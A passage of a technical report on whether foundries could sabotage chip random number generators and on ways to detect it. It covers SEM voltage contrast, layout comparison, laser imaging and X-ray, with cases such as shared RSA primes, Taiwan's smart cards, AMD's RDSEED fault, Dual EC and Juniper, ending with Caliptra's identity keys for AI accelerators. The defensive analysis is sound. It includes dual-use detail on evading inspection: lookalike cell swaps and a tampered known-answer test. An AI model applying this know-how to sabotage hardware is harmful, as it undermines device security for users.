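In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed that dopants can be distinguished with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). They used passive voltage contrast, an effect engineers already used to find faults in chips. Becker and colleagues had expected altered dopants to be practically invisible. Even a heavily doped region has only about one dopant atom for every 242 silicon atoms.

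An SEM fires a beam of electrons at the sample, and the beam knocks other electrons out of the surface. A detector counts the electrons that escape from each spot, and the count sets that spot's brightness in the image. At a suitable beam voltage, more electrons leave the surface than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged. The charge pulls some of the escaping electrons back, which makes the spot look darker.

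How dark a spot becomes depends on how easily electrons can flow in from the surrounding silicon to replace the missing ones. At a transistor's contacts, this depends on the dopant under the contact and the type of well around it, because a boundary between n-type and p-type silicon lets current through in only one direction. Sugawara and colleagues saw a different shade for each combination:

- **p-type in a p-well** looks white. The contact connects to the well and, through it, to the p-type silicon of the whole chip, so it has a large supply of electrons.
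- **n-type in an n-well** looks light grey. The contact can draw electrons only from the well.
- **p-type in an n-well** looks dark grey. Electrons have to cross a boundary, but in the direction that conducts.
- **n-type in a p-well** looks black. The boundary blocks the flow, so the contact stays charged.

The 2013 attack gives parts of a transistor the same dopant type as the well around them, where a working transistor has the opposite type. Ordinary well taps also match their wells, so the examiner needs the layout to know where taps belong.

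The test chip came from a 180-nanometre process run by the Japanese manufacturer Rohm. It contained an array of camouflaged cells and no Trojan. Each cell was a small lookup table whose contents depended only on its dopants. The array had ten versions with ten copies of each. Sugawara and colleagues polished the chip down to the layer of metal contacts just above the transistors. An optical microscope showed hardly any difference between the dopants. With the SEM, they could tell all four combinations apart, and with a focused ion beam, they could tell enough of them apart to detect a change.

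Sugawara and colleagues saw no differences in shade at magnifications of 400 times or less. At 1,500 times, p-type contacts in n-wells were white and the other three combinations were black. All four shades appeared at 6,000 times and above.

The lower magnification would probably be enough to find the inverters that Becker and colleagues designed. Whether the output is fixed at 1 or 0, these inverters have n-type dopant under at least one contact in the n-well, so a contact that should be white would be black.

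In the journal version of *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* (2015), Sugawara and colleagues estimated how many images an examiner would need. An AES core of about 15,000 gates in this process covers roughly 411,000 square micrometres, including gaps between cells. At 1,500 times magnification, each image covers 63 by 84 micrometres, so the core takes about 77 images. Quadrupling the magnification would require up to 16 times as many images, or about 1,200.

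An examiner with the layout can search only the registers. If a flip-flop is as large as six simple gates, which is a rough guess, the 256 flip-flops of K and c would fit into about eight images at the lower magnification. They would take more images if the layout software had scattered them among other cells.

Sugawara and colleagues knew which cells to look at and what to expect, and they tested only the type of dopant, not the amount. Their result therefore does not show that an SEM would reveal the weakened transistors in the power-leaking S-box or the altered threshold voltages in the generator that fails when hot.

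Voltage-contrast equipment is still improving. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a machine that strips a chip with an ion beam and photographs it without exposing it to air, which keeps the surface cleaner. Its developers demonstrated it on a memory chip and intend it for finding short circuits and insulation faults.

### Comparing a whole chip with its layout

A saboteur can also replace cells or add new ones, possibly in a part of the chip that nobody thinks to check. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested whether an examiner could find such changes in complete chips. They used four chips that Moos had designed earlier, manufactured in processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres.

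According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos could not alter the finished chips, so he altered each layout file to differ from its chip in ten places. In four places, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler. In the other six, the chip and the file had different logic cells. The rest of the team then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

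They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the underside of the transistor layer, and took several thousand SEM images. Software lined up the images with the layout file, cut out each cell and compared it with a reference picture of the same type of cell. The team found 37 of the 40 differences:

| Process | Cells | Area | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
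|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

All three missed changes were replaced cells in the 28-nanometre chip. Ruhr University Bochum reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells. The cells in the table total 3.4 million, possibly because they include filler cells. A person could check 500 suspicious cells in about a day.

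Dirt caused some of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The team did not work in a clean room or use a microscope made for photographing chips, and they expect both would improve the results.

These chips were small. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, photographing a processor of 800 square millimetres with one microscope would take about 30,000 hours, or more than three years. A random number generator occupies a tiny part of such a processor, so an examiner could photograph the generator and the circuits that handle the key within days, but would miss a change anywhere else.

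### Cells with opposite functions that look the same

Moos chose the differences at random, but a saboteur would pick replacements that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the published images to find out which cells an examiner could confuse. They compared the positions of the vias, the small vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. To remove noise, they first combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell. Their score for a pair of cells is

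1 − (matching vias / all vias in both cells)

so 0 means that the two patterns are identical. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 of these match, the score is 0.25. The team compared only cells that had the same width and different functions, since a saboteur can exchange these without disturbing their neighbours.

In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs scored 0. Four paired an inverter with a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth paired an XOR gate with an XNOR gate, which always gives the opposite answer. The 90-nanometre library had one identical XOR–XNOR pair. In the 40-nanometre library, a cell that always supplies a 1 was indistinguishable from a cell that always supplies a 0, so images alone could not confirm the constants wired into such a chip. The closest pairs in the 65-nanometre library scored 0.03.

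Sharper images would not distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places, although other small details might. Cells in the 28-nanometre library were also more alike overall, with an average score of 0.5 compared with 0.63 to 0.65 in the other three. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in smaller processes, which is plausible, but they had only one library at 28 nanometres and none below it.

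To show what a saboteur could do, the researchers exchanged two inverters and buffers in a 28-nanometre layout of Ibex, an open-source processor. In simulation, the altered processor treated every program as having full privileges. The researchers did not manufacture the altered design.

Such exchanges are less useful for weakening a random number generator. An inverted random bit is as random as the original, so swapping an inverter for a buffer in the noise path would achieve nothing. An attacker would more likely target the control logic. The registers are relatively safe from undetected cell replacement, because the team found little risk of mistaking one type of flip-flop for another.

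Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out every cell that has a lookalike with a different function. The foundry could still insert one of these cells, but it would not resemble the cell it replaced. In the 28-nanometre library, this meant excluding nine cell types. The Ibex layout became 0.013% larger and used 0.022% more power, and its timing worsened by 0.047%.

Dorschel and colleagues also tried their via comparison on the changes Moos had made. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the original method had missed at 28 nanometres. At that size it raised 91 false alarms for replaced cells, compared with 343 for the original method. On the 65-nanometre chip, however, it raised more than 5,000 because the software counted bright blemishes as vias.

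Neither team tested for changes in doping. Both compared the shapes of cells in images that do not show which dopant is where, so a chip with the altered registers described in 2013 would have passed their checks. Dorschel and colleagues expect dopant-sensitive imaging of an entire chip to be extremely costly.

An examiner doing both checks would probably have to open a separate chip for each. Puschner and colleagues removed the silicon from the back of the chip, but passive voltage contrast needs that silicon to supply electrons to the contacts.

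### How far imaging has reached in newer processes

The demonstration that an SEM can reveal altered dopants used flat transistors at 180 nanometres. Advanced chips have used fin-shaped transistors, or FinFETs, for more than a decade, and the newest replace the fins with stacked sheets of silicon. By 2009, engineers had used passive voltage contrast to find faults in 65-nanometre memory, but a faulty memory cell is easier to find than a deliberate change designed to look normal.

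Imaging of shapes has advanced much further. Engineers have stripped a 10-nanometre chip layer by layer and imaged its individual vias and lowest wires with an SEM. The vias were clear, but uneven contrast along some of the wires made them hard for conventional software to trace. X-ray researchers have imaged single transistors in a piece of a commercial 7-nanometre chip.

These results make it likely that an examiner could find added cells in a FinFET chip, and many replaced ones, but do not establish that altered dopants could be found. In many FinFET processes, the p-type contact regions contain germanium and the n-type ones do not, so swapping the types would also change the material. This might make the sabotage easier to see, and perhaps harder to carry out. Somebody would have to make a test chip to find out, as Sugawara and colleagues did for flat transistors.

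### How many chips to open

If the foundry changed a mask that it used for every chip, opening one chip is enough, provided that the examiner can recognise the change. If only a fraction f of the chips have it, the chance of finding at least one of them among m chips chosen at random is

1 − (1 − f)^m

For a 95% chance, m has to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f), rounded up:

| Share of chips altered | Chips to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
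|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With 36 hours of imaging for each chip, as in the 28-nanometre test, 299 chips would keep one microscope busy for about 15 months.

The numbers in the table are for an examination that never misses an altered chip. If it misses half of them at random, the examiner has to open 598 chips instead of 299. When a generator has 224 altered flip-flops, recognising a few of them is enough to identify the chip as altered. But if the images do not show dopants, opening more chips will not help.

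The buyer must also choose which chips to open. A foundry that selects them, or knows the buyer's choice in advance, can make sure those chips are clean. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which deals with secure areas inside processors, recommends combining destructive inspection with a cut-and-choose procedure. The buyer receives all the chips, picks some at random to open, and uses the others only if the opened ones are clean.

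Random sampling works badly against an attack on a few particular chips. If a delivery of 10,000 contains one altered chip, the buyer would have to open 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it. To make such a chip, the foundry would need an extra mask and have to process some wafers separately, which costs money and involves more people. It would also have to know where the chip was going.

Measurements that leave a chip intact can help a buyer apply what it learns from opened chips to the unopened ones. The buyer first measures every chip and then opens a random sample. If the opened chips are unaltered, the buyer can compare the rest against their earlier measurements and look more closely at any chip that clearly differs. This could reveal a small altered group that the sample missed, if the measurement is sensitive enough to show the change.

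### Power consumption and electromagnetic emissions

A chip draws current when its transistors switch, and the current produces electromagnetic emissions. An examiner can record the current or the emissions while the chip performs a known task, then compare the recording with one from a clean chip. A Trojan that adds circuits usually draws some extra current.

The dopant attack adds no circuits. Dubrova and colleagues write in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* that measurements of intact chips can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the original design. At n = 32, the 2013 attack changes 896 transistors, which is less than one in a million in a processor with more than a billion. Detection is more likely in a small security chip with a few million transistors, but most of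 the transistors in each altered flip-flop still switch as before.

Finding a clean chip for comparison is also hard. Some methods do without one by measuring many chips and sorting them into groups that behave alike. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, point out that this works only if at least one chip in the batch is clean, so it would miss a change in the mask.

Krachenfels and colleagues also mention methods that record the faint infrared light from transistors through the back of the chip and compare it with the layout. These methods can locate a change much more precisely than a measurement of the whole chip's current.

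*PATCH-FFT* (2026) uses a machine-learning model to look for unusual frequencies in a chip's power consumption, and can detect some information-leaking Trojans before they are triggered. It reports that earlier methods, which measure an idle chip's current to find the small leakage current of added gates, generally need probes on several contacts, sensors built into the chip, or calibration across many chips. An altered register has no added gates and transmits no signal, so there is little reason to expect either approach to find it.

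An examiner might have more success comparing one generator's power consumption at different times. In Intel's design, register K holds the AES key and normally changes after every output, so the power that AES uses to process the key should vary too. If sabotage had made K constant, that part of the power consumption would stay the same. This method would not need a clean chip for comparison, but noise from the rest of the processor might hide the signal.

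### Impedance and reflected radio waves

Impedance describes how strongly a circuit opposes an alternating current. It depends on the chip's wires and transistors, including which transistors are switched on. An examiner can measure it by sending a weak signal into the chip's supply. In a backscatter measurement, the examiner instead directs radio waves at the chip and records the reflection, which varies as the switching transistors change the chip's impedance. *Impedance Leakage Vulnerability and its Utilization in Reverse-engineering Embedded Software* (2023) mentions earlier work that detected Trojans through changes in the impedance of a chip's wires. Its own experiments used impedance to identify the instructions a chip was executing, which shows that the measurement also depends on what the transistors are doing.

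A constant register would therefore affect both measurements, but probably far too little to notice. According to Krachenfels and colleagues, backscatter methods can detect only larger changes to a design, and they detect inactive Trojans reliably only with many false alarms. To be detected, the added logic must have a minimum number of gates or be some distance from the signals it monitors. Altered dopants in existing flip-flops meet neither condition.

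NIST is also working on similar radio measurements. Horansky (2026), in *Measurement Research Could Help Devices Tell You If They've Been Tampered With*, presents radio-frequency fingerprinting as a way to protect buyers from substandard devices. Fingerprinting could help a buyer who fears that somebody swapped a device after it left the factory, but it would not reveal a change in the mask.

### Reading the registers with a laser

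Laser logic state imaging is better suited to finding a constant register because it shows whether individual transistors are on or off. The examiner stops the chip's clock, makes the supply voltage rise and fall slightly at a fixed frequency, and scans the back of the chip with an infrared laser, which passes through silicon. The changing voltage alters the number of free charges in the transistors, which makes the reflected light vary at the same frequency. Transistors that are on reflect differently from those that are off. Nothing has to switch during the scan, so the method also works on idle circuits.

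Krachenfels and colleagues tested the method on three reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) made in 28- and 20-nanometre processes. They imaged a clean configuration and a changed one, then subtracted one image from the other. The differences revealed a change in a single lookup table, a rerouted signal, and a flip-flop that held a 1 instead of a 0. The method also found two Trojans from a public collection, one of which added only six gates.

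To check a random number generator, an examiner would not need a clean chip. The examiner could let the generator reseed, stop the clock, take a picture of the registers and repeat. A sound flip-flop has an even chance of changing at each reseed. Among 256 sound flip-flops, the expected number that show the same value in 20 pictures is

256/2^19 ≈ 0.0005

In the altered generator with n = 32, 224 outputs would stay the same in every picture.

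The attack fixes a flip-flop's outputs, but most of its inner transistors continue to follow the seed, so a blurred image of the whole flip-flop would still change from one reseed to the next. The examiner has to look at the output transistors or the inputs of the gates they drive, which would not change. In one of the team's experiments, three lookup tables connected to a flip-flop changed visibly along with it, so checking the connected gates seems feasible.

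The resolution may be good enough for FinFETs. The laser spot in these experiments was about one micrometre wide, much larger than a transistor, but it moved in steps of a few nanometres, so neighbouring points in the image combined signals from the same transistors in different proportions. A special lens can reduce the resolution limit to 250 nanometres. According to Krachenfels and colleagues, this is enough to separate individual transistors in a 14-nanometre process, and Intel has used the method on single inverters in a 14-nanometre test chip.

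The pictures might also reveal the altered dopants directly, since doping affects how silicon reflects the laser. The team expected this to work but had no chip with altered dopants to try it on. Their experiments on FPGAs support the claim that the method can read a flip-flop, which is all the repeated-reseed test requires.

The chip survives, but the examination takes some preparation. The laser must reach the back of the silicon, which many modern packages allow once the lid is off. On two of the three circuit boards, the team replaced the voltage regulator. They also removed the larger capacitors that smooth the supply, and suggested that future boards could have switches to disconnect them. A designer who wants this check also has to build in a way to stop the generator's clock at a chosen moment.

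Other experiments used the same method to extract a key from a microcontroller's memory. As with open test ports, the examination should therefore happen before the chip generates its identity key, or on sample chips that nobody will use afterwards.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through a chip, so an examiner can image it from many angles and a computer can reconstruct all its layers in three dimensions. Preparing the chip destroyed it in the experiments that achieved the finest detail, although researchers often describe the method as non-destructive.

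In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at NIST (2026) describe an X-ray instrument built around a scanning electron microscope, which makes it small enough for an ordinary laboratory. They ground down a 130-nanometre chip until only six circuit layers and 8.6 micrometres of silicon were left, then coated the back with platinum, which gives off X-rays when the electron beam strikes it. The instrument resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometres, fine enough to show the chip's 160-nanometre wires.

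The scan covered about 25 by 10 micrometres and took just over ten hours, compared with 240 hours using the previous detector. The team calculates that less than two hours would have given comparable quality. Even at two hours per scan, a square millimetre would take about 11 months. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), which covers an earlier stage of this work, states that the chip stops working during preparation. The method's developers call it non-destructive because they can repeat the measurement on the same sample.

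The finest X-ray images so far come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. EPFL's *X-ray world record* reports a resolution of four nanometres, achieved in 2024 at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The researchers moved the sample through the beam in tiny steps, recorded the scattered X-rays at each step, and used a computer to calculate the image. The sample was less than five micrometres across and had been cut from a commercial chip with an ion beam.

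Collecting the data took 40 hours. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour. X-rays can in principle also image an uncut chip, but Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. The team is also looking for ways to lower the X-ray dose, because radiation can damage the sample.

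X-ray images show the chip's structure but not the values in its registers. They could reveal rewiring or a replaced cell that keeps a register's value from changing. If only the dopant differs, the image would have to show which foreign atom is present in a region that is more than 99% silicon, and these experiments did not attempt that.

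## Weak keys found in deployed devices

Anyone can look for weak keys by comparing public keys, whereas checking a chip's dopants takes an electron microscope. In 2012, two groups of researchers collected millions of public keys from devices in use and found that they could break tens of thousands. The causes that researchers have since traced were accidents, mostly in software. The best evidence of deliberate weakening concerns Dual EC, an algorithm that a US intelligence agency designed, and doesn't involve a foundry.

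### Two surveys of the internet

Most of the broken keys were for RSA, a public-key system older than elliptic-curve cryptography. A device generates two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N. Nobody can factor a sound N in a reasonable time. But if two devices share one prime, computing the greatest common divisor (GCD) of their N values reveals it within microseconds. Dividing each N by the shared prime then gives the other one. With small numbers, 77 and 91 share the factor 7, and dividing by it leaves 11 and 13.

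Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, scanned all public addresses of the older internet protocol, IPv4. They collected keys for TLS, which protects web connections, and for SSH, which protects remote logins:

| | TLS hosts | SSH hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts that supplied a key | 12,828,613 | 10,216,363 |
| Same key as another host, for any reason | 7,770,232 | 6,642,222 |
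| Same key as another host, apparently unsafe | 714,243 | 981,166 |
| RSA key broken through a shared prime | 64,081 | 2,459 |
| DSA key broken through repeated randomness in signatures | – | 105,728 |

Most of the repeated keys were harmless, for example because one company used the same key on many servers. Of the unsafe TLS hosts, 670,391 used a default key that the manufacturer had installed in every device of that model. Only 43,852 had apparently generated the same key as another host because of poor randomness.

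The researchers had 11.2 million distinct RSA keys, and comparing them pair by pair would have taken about 30 years. Instead, they multiplied all the keys together to get a product P, then calculated for each key N

gcd(N, (P mod N²)/N)

Dividing P, the product of all the keys, by one key N leaves the product of the others, and taking remainders keeps the numbers small. The greatest common divisor of N and that product is 1 unless N shares a prime with another key. The calculation took 5.5 hours on one processor core and broke 16,717 distinct keys.

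Nearly all the affected hosts were routers, firewalls and similar devices that generate keys automatically when first switched on. To find out why, Heninger and colleagues disabled the entropy sources in Linux that such devices often lack, and started a computer 1,000 times. The supposedly random output was completely predictable when the SSH server would start. Even an ordinary server took 66 seconds to collect the 192 bits of entropy that Linux required before refreshing this output, long after the SSH server had drawn its seed.

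The researchers also explained why many keys shared only one prime. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, mixes the time in seconds into its random number generator while it makes a key. Two devices that start in the same state generate the same first prime. If their clocks then reach the next second at different points in the search for the second prime, the second primes differ.

Elliptic-curve keys have no prime factors to share, so comparing elliptic-curve identity keys would reveal only exact duplicates and miss many of the partial failures that the RSA surveys found.

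The DSA results reveal another danger. DSA, like its elliptic-curve version, needs a fresh secret number k for every signature. Anyone who learns k for one signature (r, s) on a message with hash H can calculate the private key x:

x = (ks − H)/r mod q

Here q is a public prime, unrelated to the RSA prime. If a sabotaged generator causes the chip to sign with a guessable k, it could therefore expose an identity key, even one that came from a sound source.

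For *Public Keys*, Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues independently gathered 11.7 million public keys, mostly from existing collections, without scanning the internet themselves. These included 6.4 million distinct RSA keys, of which the team broke 12,934, or 0.2%. One prime appeared in 4,627 of the broken keys. The team did not reveal which devices were affected.

"Ron was wrong, Whit is right" called one group of RSA keys "the most intriguing – or suspicious". Each key in the group was made from two of the same nine primes, and all 36 possible pairs occurred. Heninger and colleagues found the same pattern in 576 IBM devices for managing servers remotely, so both sets of keys almost certainly came from the same product. With 36 roughly equally likely keys, each device had only about five bits of unpredictability. A saboteur would be unlikely to choose so few, because anyone who compared the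 keys could break them.

*Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, reports that after the surveys several manufacturers issued warnings and developers repaired the fault in Linux. The problem has since shrunk. For *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices*, the security company Bitsight sampled ten million RSA keys from each year, and the number that shared a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to about 1,200 in 2021.

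### Taiwan's citizen cards

The devices in the internet surveys mostly relied on software for their randomness. Taiwan's citizen smart cards are closer to chips with their own identity keys, because each card generates an RSA key pair with a hardware random number generator and keeps the private key on the card. Citizens use the cards to file taxes and deal with government agencies online.

For *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013), Bernstein, Chang and colleagues downloaded the public certificates in March 2012. They broke 184 of more than two million distinct 1,024-bit keys. The GCD method broke 103 of the 184 in 45 minutes.

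The most common shared prime, found in 46 keys, began with two 1 bits followed almost entirely by zeros. Others repeated a short pattern such as 001. Evidently the generator had produced a constant or repeating output, and the card had set the top two bits to 1 and taken the next prime.

The researchers generated 164 primes with the same kind of pattern and tested whether any of them divided other keys. Adding longer patterns brought the total number of broken keys to 125. They then used Coppersmith's method, which can recover a prime when most of its bits are known, to find primes that differed from a pattern in a few places. Of the 184 keys they broke, 81 shared no prime with any other key, so comparing keys alone would not have found them.

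The weak keys came from a random number generator in a Renesas chip that sometimes failed. The chip had health tests that could have caught such failures, but about 10,000 cards were issued with those tests switched off. The cards also did not condition the raw bits, so the patterns stayed visible.

Both the chip and the card had security certificates. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* (2013), the researchers' website, lists approvals from American, Canadian and German authorities. The American certificate covered only a mode that ran the health tests, but the card could also run without them. The German certificate for the chip left the processing of random numbers to whoever wrote the card's software. Each certificate could therefore be accurate even though the card generated worthless keys.

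Testing a few cards might not have revealed the problem either. A citizen normally has two keys, so 10,000 cards would hold about 20,000. If all 184 bad keys came from those cards, fewer than 1 in 100 keys were bad, and a tester who examined 20 keys would have had only about a 17% chance of finding one.

The authorities first replaced only the cards whose keys shared primes. Bernstein and colleagues objected that a repeated prime means the generator can't be trusted, so every key from the same hardware needs replacing. After they reported further broken keys in 2013, the authorities set out to trace the whole batch.

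### Faults in processors and wireless chips

Many processors that offer RDRAND also have an RDSEED instruction, which supplies fresh entropy for seeding other generators. In October 2025, Price (2025) reported in *x86/amd* that RDSEED on AMD's Zen 5 processors could return zero while signaling success. Under heavy load, more than 10% of the calls that signaled success returned zero this way.

AMD confirmed the fault a week later. It affects the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form. AMD began releasing corrections in late October and, in the meantime, advised using the 64-bit form or treating a zero as a failure.

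Suppose a program had built a 256-bit seed from eight 32-bit calls, each with a 10% chance of returning zero. If the failures were independent, one seed in 100 million would be all zeros, so the min-entropy would be about 27 bits. About one seed in 43,000 would contain at least six zeros and so have no more than 64 unknown bits. Most seeds would still be infeasible to guess. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains Linux's random number generator, explained in reply to Price that Linux was in little danger because it collects far more bits than it needs.

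Donenfeld also asked how anyone would know whether RDRAND had the same fault. RDRAND's output comes from a DRBG, and if part of the DRBG's key were fixed at zero, he wrote, "we probably wouldn't notice". The 2013 dopant attack deliberately creates a similar fault. The RDSEED fault was noticed because the zeros reached software without passing through a DRBG, which would have hidden them.

Cyan Skillfish, a variant of an older AMD processor, had a cruder version of the fault. Its RDSEED instruction always returned 32 ones, although RDRAND worked correctly, so Xen Project developers disabled RDSEED on that chip (Xen Project, 2025).

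Three faults in chips from Silicon Labs, which makes wireless chips for connected devices, became public in 2026:

- The RS9116's hardware generator produces predictable values in power-save mode, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-3290* (2026).
- Software for the EFR32xG27 used the key from the chip's PUF incorrectly, which made the keys it generated for users predictable. NVD's *CVE-2026-2815 Detail* describes the fault, and GCVE (2026) classifies it as a seed with too few possible values.
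- The SiWx917 started its DRBG from a predictable seed, so all random numbers in its code for Matter, a smart-home standard, came from the same stream. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-6924* (2026) dates this record to July.

Some of these accidental faults resemble triggered Trojans. AMD's chip returned zeros under heavy load and the RS9116 fails when it saves power, so a tester who ran either chip under other conditions could easily have missed the fault.

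### Dual EC

Dual EC is a DRBG based on an elliptic curve. NIST included it in the first version of its DRBG standard in June 2006. The algorithm has two fixed, public points on the curve, P and Q, and a secret state s. Each step calculates a new state and an output from it:

s₁ = x(s₀P)

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

where x(·) takes the first coordinate of a point. The generator releases 30 of the 32 bytes of r₁.

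Whoever chooses the points P and Q can create the trapdoor by making P equal dQ, where d is a secret number. An attacker who knows d can compute the generator's next state from an output by trying the 65,536 possible values of the missing two bytes. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the trapdoor publicly in August 2007, and Dodis and colleagues later analysed it in general form.

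The mathematics proves only that somebody could have such a d. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) collected the evidence about who had it. John Kelsey of NIST confirmed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) provided the algorithm. In an October 2004 email to Kelsey, Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, described Q as in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a way that would have made such a private key hard to know, and that he was not allowed to discuss this idea publicly. The NSA later said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

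In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC after that report. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in one of RSA's products.

The claim that the NSA kept d is still an inference, but a strong one, because the agency chose the points, opposed the obvious safeguard and, according to press reports, worked to spread the algorithm. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen conclude that the evidence strongly suggests a deliberate, coordinated attack.

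### Someone else's key in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, with its own value for the constant Q. The company later said that it passed the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the raw output an attacker needs. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) examined dozens of versions of the firewall's software and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. The code for both generators used the same loop counter, which had already reached its limit when the second generator was due to start.

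In the same 2008 release, the random number that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of a connection grew from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of an output to recover the generator's state, so this change made the attack possible. It is unknown whether anyone knew the d for Juniper's original Q, and the company has not explained how it generated Q.

In 2012, someone altered Juniper's source code and replaced the point Q. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the known-answer test so that the test still passed. Juniper distributed the altered software until December 2015, when it announced that it had found unauthorized code. Checkoway and colleagues installed a Q of their own on a real firewall and decrypted connections from recorded traffic, confirming that the attack works. The intruder presumably knew the d for the new Q, since there would have been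 little reason to change the point otherwise.

The attacker's identity is less certain. In 2021, Bloomberg named APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Juniper employees also told Bloomberg that the US Department of Defense had insisted on Dual EC. CyberScoop, reporting on a congressional inquiry into the case, noted that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible.

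The laboratory that certified the firewalls did not notice that the second generator never ran. No test of the output could have revealed the new Q, because the numbers looked the same as before to anyone without the secret.

### Foundry Trojans in commercial chips

None of these cases involves a foundry that altered a chip. The Dual EC weakness was in a published algorithm, and Juniper's intruder changed software. The Renesas and AMD faults were in hardware, but both produced recognizably bad output, which a competent saboteur would avoid. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice, but their statement does not cover the years since.

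Even a complete absence of reports would be weak evidence that no foundry has done this. For a report to appear, somebody would have to open an affected chip, use a method that can reveal the change, recognize it and publish the finding. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that a foundry has sabotaged some product, and let d now stand for the probability that the public would have heard about it. After no report, the probability is

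p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10% and each of the four steps has a one-in-three chance of happening, given that the earlier ones happened. Then d is about 1.2%, and the absence of reports lowers p only from 10% to 9.9%. If examiners inspected so many chips that d was 90%, the absence of reports would lower p to 1.1%. These figures are made up, but the true d is probably small, because chip companies rarely open their products to look for tampering and the usual images of cell shapes do not show dopants.

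A saboteur may also want the weakness to look like a mistake if someone finds it. Lecture slides from UC San Diego quote a Washington Post report on cipher machines that intelligence agencies secretly weakened and that dozens of countries used from the 1950s to the 2000s. The people who weakened the machines wanted flaws that statistical tests would not detect and that, if found, would look like "implementation or human errors".

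An accident is still the better first explanation for a bad generator, because so many accidental flaws have been found. They were easy to find because nobody had designed them to stay hidden. Comparing keys exposed the flawed routers, but it would not expose a foundry that left 64 unpredictable bits in each key.

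## Whether a foundry could make an AI accelerator's identity key predictable

Weakening an accelerator's random number generator makes its identity key guessable only if the key depends on that generator. In two open security designs, Caliptra and OpenTitan, the secret behind a chip's key can come from the chip's own generator or from a factory server. NVIDIA puts a private key into every H100, its first AI processor with hardware protection for data in use, but its published descriptions don't specify where that key comes from. A foundry could therefore try the attack on some designs, but it is unknown whether it would work on NVIDIA's processors.

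### Caliptra

Caliptra is a small security block that chip makers build into larger chips. It gives each chip an identity and signs reports about the software the chip runs. Microsoft says it founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains Caliptra, publishes its specification, hardware design and firmware. Caliptra's intended uses include data-centre processors such as GPUs and other accelerators.

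A Caliptra identity starts from a 512-bit secret called the UDS seed (for "unique device secret"). In the newer configuration, called subsystem mode, a chip maker has two options:

- Caliptra reads the 512 bits from the random number generator on the chip.
- Something outside Caliptra supplies them, such as a hardware security module in the factory. The specification also allows a method specific to the chip, which could be a PUF.

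In the older configuration, called passive mode, chip makers follow the procedure from Caliptra 1.0, in which the secret came from outside.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the factory sequence. Test equipment puts the chip into a manufacturing state and requests the secret. If the chip is to generate its own secret, Caliptra checks the state at power-up, draws the random bits and sends them to one-time-programmable fuses. It then derives two key pairs from the secret, one using a 384-bit elliptic curve and the other using ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The chip sends out a certificate request with an integrity tag. A hardware security module checks the tag and signs the certificate, and the test equipment moves the chip into its production state.

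The second key pair does not help against a weakened generator, because both pairs come from the same secret. A foundry could test its guesses at the secret against whichever public key takes less work to compute.

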